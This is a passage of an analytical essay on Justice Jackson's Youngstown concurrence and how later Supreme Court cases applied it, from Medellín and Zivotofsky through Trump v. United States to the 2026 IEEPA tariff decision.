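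The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Dames & Moore* as one of a narrow group of cases about executive agreements that settled civil claims, a practice more than 200 years old. Bush's memorandum instead ordered state courts to reopen final criminal judgments. The government could not name an earlier directive of that kind, and had itself called the memorandum "unprecedented action." Bush could still seek compliance by other lawful means, such as asking state officials to act. In 2004, Oklahoma's governor had commuted the death sentence of another prisoner in the *Avena* case after the State Department urged him to consider the country's treaty obligations.

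Roberts's third and fourth steps are open to question. A treaty that creates no domestic law leaves the law as it was, and the Senate may have had no view on what a president could do with his other powers. Stevens pointed out that the Senate has attached declarations of non-self-execution to some treaties, but not to the Charter. Without such a declaration, Roberts inferred the Senate's understanding, largely from the words "undertakes to comply," and then inferred a prohibition from that understanding. The understanding was also the Senate's alone, while Jackson's categories concern the will of Congress. Breyer thought the treaties already bound the courts, and observed that Congress had "done nothing to suggest the contrary."

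The best defense of the result is that a president could otherwise turn treaty promises into domestic law without the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties. This is close to Black's argument in the steel case that presidents may not make law, and Roberts quoted Black. The argument probably supports the result better than the Court's choice of category does. Even in category two, Bush would have needed either some power of his own to override state criminal procedure or a history of similar presidential orders, and there was no such history. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear what the case means for presidential claims that do not involve treaties.

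### Exclusive power: *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*

In *Medellín* the U.S. Supreme Court had to infer Congress's opposition, but *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) concerned a statute that the executive openly refused to follow. Harry Truman had recognized Israel in 1948, but no president from Truman to the time of the case had acknowledged any country's sovereignty over Jerusalem. The State Department therefore wrote only "Jerusalem" as the birthplace in the passports of Americans born there. In 2002 Congress required the Secretary of State to write "Israel" if the citizen asked. Bush signed the act containing this provision, but declared that treating it as mandatory would interfere with his constitutional authority. Menachem Zivotofsky was born in Jerusalem that year to American parents, who sued when the State Department would not put "Israel" in his passport.

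The statute used the word "shall," so the government had little choice but to concede that the case fell into category three. It therefore had to show that the statute interfered with an exclusive presidential power.

Six justices sided with the government on passports, and Anthony Kennedy wrote for five of them. Clarence Thomas agreed with the result for a different reason, arguing that Article II gives the President every foreign-affairs power that the Constitution does not assign elsewhere. Roberts, Antonin Scalia and Samuel Alito dissented.

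Kennedy relied on the power of recognition, the formal acknowledgment that a territory is a state or that a regime is its government, which can also cover a state's borders. A recognized government can sue in American courts and may claim immunity if sued. The Constitution doesn't mention recognition, but it directs the President to "receive Ambassadors." Leading writers of the 17th and 18th centuries held that only sovereign states could send ambassadors, so receiving one implied recognizing the state that sent him. A country can also recognize another by making a treaty with it or sending it an ambassador. Only the President can begin either step, though the Senate must approve. Kennedy added a practical argument that foreign governments need a clear answer about their status, and that only the President can always speak with one voice.

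Justice Kennedy admitted that no precedent settled whether the power to recognize foreign governments belonged to the President alone. A 1964 decision had called recognition "exclusively a function of the Executive," but that case involved no conflict between a president and Congress. The history was also mixed. George Washington received revolutionary France's ambassador in 1793 without consulting Congress. In 1818 the House defeated Henry Clay's attempt to fund a minister to what is now Argentina, partly because members thought recognition was the President's decision. But Andrew Jackson wrote that nobody had properly examined which branch held the power, and Lincoln did not want to recognize Haiti and Liberia without Congress's approval. Kennedy thought Jackson and Lincoln had simply chosen to cooperate with Congress. He concluded that Congress had, on the whole, accepted the President's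 power as exclusive.

Kennedy still had to connect the recognition power to passports. He conceded that writing "Israel" in a passport would not formally recognize anything, but reasoned that the power would mean little if Congress could make the President contradict his own position in an official document. He took the title of the statute's section, which referred to Jerusalem "as the Capital of Israel," as further evidence that Congress was trying to override that position.

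The government had claimed a much broader exclusive power, covering diplomatic relations and "the bulk of foreign-affairs powers," citing the description of the President in *Curtiss-Wright* as the nation's "sole organ" in foreign affairs. Kennedy declined to accept so broad a claim. Like Jackson, he discounted the *Curtiss-Wright* language because Congress had authorized what the President did in that case. Congress could still respond to a recognition decision by imposing an embargo, refusing to confirm an ambassador or even declaring war.

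Roberts called the decision "a first," because the Court had never accepted a president's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs. *Myers*, the earlier case in Jackson's footnote that a president had won, was about firing a postmaster. Roberts doubted that the recognition power was exclusive. The Constitution lists receiving ambassadors among the President's duties, and Alexander Hamilton wrote before ratification that this was "more a matter of dignity than of authority." The Senate also shares the powers over treaties and appointments, so they are poor evidence of an exclusive power.

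The dissenters had a stronger argument that the statute had nothing to do with recognition. Scalia, whose dissent Roberts joined, pointed to an earlier law that let Americans born in Taiwan list "Taiwan" as their birthplace. The State Department complied and noted in its manual that the United States does not recognize Taiwan as a country. It could have done the same for Jerusalem. Kennedy's worry about contradiction also seems inconsistent with his view that Congress may impose embargoes and declare war, which would contradict a president far more forcefully than a line in a passport. He would reply that those measures express Congress's own position, whereas the passport law required the President to state a position that was not his.

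The decision's reach is uncertain. The journal article *Zivotofsky II's Two Visions for Foreign Relations Law* (2017) calls its meaning for later cases something of a puzzle and traces the disagreement between Kennedy and Roberts to two competing visions of foreign relations law. Kennedy's holding covers only recognition and official statements about it, but the Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) suggests that his reasoning could help the executive in other disputes. Scalia similarly complained that arguments about speaking with one voice will always favor a single president over a Congress of many members.

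### What counted as Congress's will

The Court was much more willing to find consent in *Dames & Moore* than in *Medellín*. Rehnquist inferred Congress's approval from related statutes, failed bills and a few months without a protest. Roberts would not infer authority from treaties that committed the country to comply with the judgment, and he inferred a refusal from how only one chamber, the Senate, had understood those treaties when it approved them. Much of the difference probably comes from the long history of presidents settling claims and from the states' control of their own criminal law. The contrast also shows that a president's place on Rehnquist's spectrum depends heavily on which evidence a court chooses to count.

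In *Zivotofsky*, Congress lost even though it had expressed its will in a statute. Kennedy used the acquiescence of earlier Congresses to help show that the president's power was exclusive. Roberts objected that, under *Medellín*, acquiescence is irrelevant when a president claims a power to disregard a statute. But Kennedy was using it as evidence of what the Constitution means. That gives silence a more lasting effect than it had in *Dames & Moore* (1981), because no statute can take back an exclusive power. The Congressional Research Service therefore suggests that Congress consider whether courts might read its response to a president's claim as giving up the power.

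## Why a lone concurrence became the governing test, and the objections to it

Formally, Jackson's concurrence should count for much less than Black's opinion, because Black wrote for a majority of five and Jackson only for himself. Yet Rehnquist, Roberts and Kennedy all worked from Jackson's categories, as do most scholars. According to the history website Bunk, the concurrence received some appreciative academic commentary when it appeared but little other attention until a later revival. The law review essay *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* quotes Roberts telling the senators considering him for chief justice in 2005 that the right approach was "the one set forth in Justice Jackson's concurring opinion."

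### How Jackson overtook Black

Jackson's concurrence became the governing test partly because Black's strict rule lacked a majority. Perhaps two justices, Black and Douglas, supported it without qualification, because Frankfurter, Jackson, Burton and Clark all gave weight to what Congress had done.

This explains the decline of Black's rule better than the rise of Jackson's opinion, since courts could have turned to Frankfurter's, Burton's or Clark's instead. But those opinions were less useful in later cases because each left large questions open. Jackson's scheme covers every presidential act, though it does not always settle whether the act is lawful.

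The scheme also suits the way presidents now govern. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), quotes the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who write that most important presidential actions "rest at least in part on statutory authorization." By his count, presidents have invoked IEEPA alone more than 70 times. Disputes over such acts usually concern how far a statute reaches, and Black said little about that because Truman relied on no statute. Black's rule is probably too strict where no statute applies. When Reagan suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran, he changed their legal rights by executive order, which looks much like lawmaking.

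The Supreme Court still uses Black's opinion, though. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), Roberts began with Black's rule that a president's authority must stem from an act of Congress or the Constitution before turning to Jackson. A court can apply Black's rule to look for a source of power, then use Jackson's categories to help judge how far that power goes.

Later majorities removed the formal problem by adopting Jackson's framework. In *Medellín*, Roberts wrote for the Court that Jackson's scheme "provides the accepted framework for evaluating executive action in this area." In *Zivotofsky*, as Fisher notes, the Court turned to "Justice Jackson's familiar tripartite framework." Rehnquist had been Jackson's law clerk, and Roberts had been Rehnquist's. Those ties may have helped the opinion gain acceptance, but Kennedy also relied on it and had no such tie.

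Kennedy had already used the categories in a concurrence in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), where he called the three-part scheme the proper framework. The case concerned military commissions that President George W. Bush had set up to try prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The Court held the commissions unlawful because they did not comply with Congress's statute on military justice or with the Geneva Conventions. It cited Jackson for the point that a president may not disregard limits Congress has set in a proper exercise of its own war powers.

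### Objections and replies

The National Constitution Center's *Does the Separation of Powers Need a Rewrite* calls the concurrence elegant but criticizes it for giving judges little guidance when Congress is silent. Jackson would probably have agreed, since he expected such cases to depend more on events than on theory. His defenders can reply that a fixed rule would do harm. A presumption in the President's favor would give him any power that Congress had neglected to deny, and a presumption against him would stop him from acting in an unforeseen crisis. Congress can also end the uncertainty by legislating. Later courts have partly filled the gap by looking for long practice that Congress knew about and tolerated. That works for claims settlement but doesn't help with new kinds of presidential acts, where judges need guidance most.

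Another objection is that the choice of category often decides the case, and judges have a good deal of freedom in choosing. Jackson and Vinson drew opposite conclusions from the same labor and defense statutes. Rehnquist found approval in failed bills, and Roberts found a refusal in treaties that contained no prohibition. Any test that depends on what Congress wants will have this problem, including Frankfurter's and Clark's. Jackson's scheme at least requires a judge to say what he thinks Congress decided, so a dissenter can answer him on the evidence. Some cases also leave little room for choice. In *Zivotofsky*, the word "shall" in the passport law put the case in category three, although the President still won.

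Congress can much more easily correct a court that wrongly denies the President a power than one that wrongly finds that Congress granted it. The President will gladly sign a bill giving him a power, but he can veto a bill that takes one back. Justice Neil Gorsuch makes this argument in his *Learning Resources* concurrence. Kavanaugh replies that Congress can use its control of spending and appointments as leverage, and he gives examples of statutes that did restrict earlier grants.

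Mark Rosen raises a more basic problem about war in *Revisiting Youngstown* (2007). He says nearly all legal analysts think Jackson's framework correctly resolves conflicts between Congress and the commander in chief, but they have not examined its assumption that Congress should prevail. Jackson recognized that the two branches' military powers may overlap, and he subtracted Congress's powers from the President's wherever they do. For example, if Congress forbade American forces to pursue an enemy across a certain border, its power to make rules for the armed forces would overlap with the President's power to direct a campaign. Jackson's framework would favor Congress once a court found that its power covered the subject, but a different rule could favor the President on battlefield decisions. Rosen argues that nobody has yet justified Congress's priority, though he does not say it is wrong.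 He suggests that courts compare the institutions and the context, as they do when resolving other conflicts of authority.

The best reply comes from the Constitution's text, which gives Congress power to make the laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the powers of the whole government, including the President's. In *Little v. Barreme*, the Supreme Court also enforced Congress's limits during a naval conflict. *Hamdan* supports the reply less than it seems to, because the government there did not dispute that Congress, acting within its own war powers, could bind the President. The reply gives a good reason to prefer Congress in general, but it does not establish where command of a campaign begins.

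Another objection is that the steel case may have been one of a kind. Devins and Fisher stress the hostile press and the government's disastrous opening argument, and courts mostly avoided disputes over the war power in the following half century. Some defenders of presidential war power do not regard the steel case as a foreign-affairs case, because it concerned the taking of private property at home. These points are good reasons not to treat the 1952 result as proof that judges will stop a wartime president. They are weaker objections to Jackson's categories, because the Court has since applied those under quite different political conditions, sometimes in the President's favor.

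Some progressive commentators have recently called for courts to stay out of disputes between Congress and the President, at least where doing so would let Congress's restrictions on him take effect. The essay *Life and Afterlife in the Steel Seizure Case* uses the later embrace of Jackson's concurrence to argue for a different view of the Court's role.

### Exclusive power and criminal immunity

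Jackson gave no test for exclusive powers, which mattered a great deal in *Trump v. United States*. In August 2023 a federal grand jury indicted former President Donald Trump on four counts for conspiring to overturn his defeat in the 2020 election. He claimed immunity for his official acts. Roberts, writing for six justices on most points, held that a former president has absolute immunity for acts within his "conclusive and preclusive" authority, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts.

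Roberts based the absolute immunity on Jackson's third category. He reasoned that Congress cannot regulate how the President uses a power that belongs to him alone, so it cannot make that use a crime, even through a statute that applies to everyone and never mentions the President. Nor can courts try a case that would examine that use. Roberts's examples of exclusive powers included pardons, the recognition of foreign governments and the removal of executive officers. He then added Trump's discussions with Justice Department officials, because investigation and prosecution belong to the executive. Trump was therefore immune from prosecution for allegedly threatening to replace the acting attorney general for resisting his requests. Roberts acknowledged that the argument for absolute immunity does not extend to powers the President shares with Congress, citing Jackson's "zone of twilight."

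This goes well beyond what Jackson wrote. He asked whether a president's order was valid when Congress opposed it, not whether the president could later be prosecuted for giving it. Vladeck, in *91. The Broader Article II Implications of the Trump Immunity Ruling*, points out that Roberts's majority opinion repeatedly cites Jackson's discussion of preclusive power but none of his caution about it. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* makes a similar complaint about the removal power. Jackson had reported that the Roosevelt administration continued to assert an exclusive power of removal in executive agencies, and Roberts cited him as if he had endorsed that claim. Roberts hardly needed Jackson for that point, since he could rely on *Myers*. His bigger step was to extend the president's exclusive power from removing officials to every discussion with them about prosecutions,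 which Jackson's concurrence does not support.

Dissenting in *Trump v. United States*, Sotomayor (2024) wrote that the ruling "makes a mockery" of the principle that no man is above the law. She allowed that a narrow immunity for truly exclusive powers might have some appeal in a case that raised the issue, but she thought the majority had defined those powers far too broadly. The dissenters warned that a president could order subordinates to commit serious crimes and remain immune.

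The *Power and Immunity* essay rejects one possible reading of the decision, under which no statute could govern the President's dealings with officials who carry out the law. It notes that the majority cited Black's rule with approval and gave no sign of abandoning *Youngstown*. That seems right. Even so, the Court expanded the list of exclusive powers, and Jackson's categories can't be used to show that this was a mistake, because applying them requires already knowing which powers are exclusive.

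### Tariffs and the meaning of authorization

*Learning Resources* concerned Jackson's first category, in which a president claims authorization from Congress. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. These included 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and at least 10 percent on imports from all countries, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize any tariffs.

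The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. Under Jackson's test, a president without such power loses whether Congress has been silent or has refused, so only category one, where Congress has authorized the action, could save the tariffs. Roberts therefore did not need to assign a category and did not do so. He quoted Jackson only on emergencies and on power slipping through Congress's fingers.

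The dispute was over two words in IEEPA, which lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign-owned property. Roberts, here writing for all six, observed that the statute lists nine verbs and never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. "Regulate" also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, answered that President Richard Nixon had imposed a tariff in 1971 and defended it in court under the same words in the Trading with the Enemy Act. An appeals court upheld that tariff in 1975, two years before Congress used the words again in IEEPA. Kavanaugh also saw no sensible reason for Congress to let a president ban imports but not tax them. Roberts thought the 1975 decision, a single limited ruling from a specialized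 court, was not enough to establish what the phrase meant.

Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive must show clear authorization for powers of vast economic and political significance. The Court had already used it to stop the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. The statutes in those cases arguably covered what the executive did, but the Court doubted that Congress had meant to grant so much power. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson found the doctrine unnecessary because they reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

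The major questions doctrine is hard to reconcile with category one. Jackson included "implied" authorization in that category and told courts to interpret such acts generously. A judge who applies the doctrine to a very large claim of power starts from doubt and will seldom accept an implied grant. A court can apply both ideas by first deciding whether Congress clearly granted the power, and then presuming that acts under the grant are valid. But the presumption then makes little difference in the biggest cases, where the whole dispute is usually about what the statute means.

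Kavanaugh used Jackson's concurrence to argue that the major questions doctrine does not belong in foreign affairs. Jackson wrote in his second footnote that the strict limits on delegating power over internal affairs do not apply to external affairs. Kavanaugh reasoned that the doctrine exists partly to protect those limits, so where they are weak, courts should read the statute as they ordinarily would. The footnote only partly supports him, because it concerns how much power Congress may delegate, not how much it delegated in a particular statute. Jackson's phrase about "the widest latitude of judicial interpretation" supports him better, but it describes acts that Congress has already authorized.

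Gorsuch proposed a narrower exception. He thought the doctrine does not apply when a president uses only his own constitutional powers, and may apply with less force when those powers overlap with Congress's. This is close to Jackson's reasoning, since a president with some power of his own needs less from Congress. Kavanaugh cited Jackson against this proposal too, quoting his complaint that people use words like "inherent" without fixed meanings. He predicted that courts would struggle to decide which foreign-affairs powers are the President's own.

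The two also disagreed about *Dames & Moore*. Kavanaugh argued that Rehnquist had accepted much less than clear authorization when he upheld the suspension of claims, and that the case would almost certainly have come out differently under the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch replied that Reagan had some independent power to settle claims, whereas Trump had none over tariffs. Roberts, for the majority, called the decision "exceedingly narrow" and noted that even there the Court had found no authority for the suspension in IEEPA's text. A president will now find it harder to use *Dames & Moore* as general permission to infer Congress's consent from related statutes.

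The reach of the major questions doctrine is uncertain because only three justices applied it to the tariffs. Kavanaugh counted six who would not apply it in foreign affairs, three who do not accept it anywhere and three who would exempt foreign affairs. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, adds that Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule protecting Congress's constitutional powers, while Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute in context.

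Del Terzo applies Gorsuch's approach to other subjects by asking what power a president would have left if the statute he relied on failed. He would have none over federal spending, because the Constitution requires an appropriation by law. Export controls on computer chips are a harder case. A president may have some independent authority over technology with military uses, but very little over chips for civilian customers.

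War could change the answer for tariffs as well. Kavanaugh thinks history supports the President having his own power to impose tariffs in wartime, and Gorsuch acknowledges a "healthy debate" about it. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs*, warns that "wartime" is flexible enough to create an enormous loophole. A president who took that route could claim some tariff power of his own. The court would then have to decide whether Congress, by capping tariffs and setting time limits in other statutes, had implicitly refused him anything more. Jackson asked much the same question about Truman and the mills.
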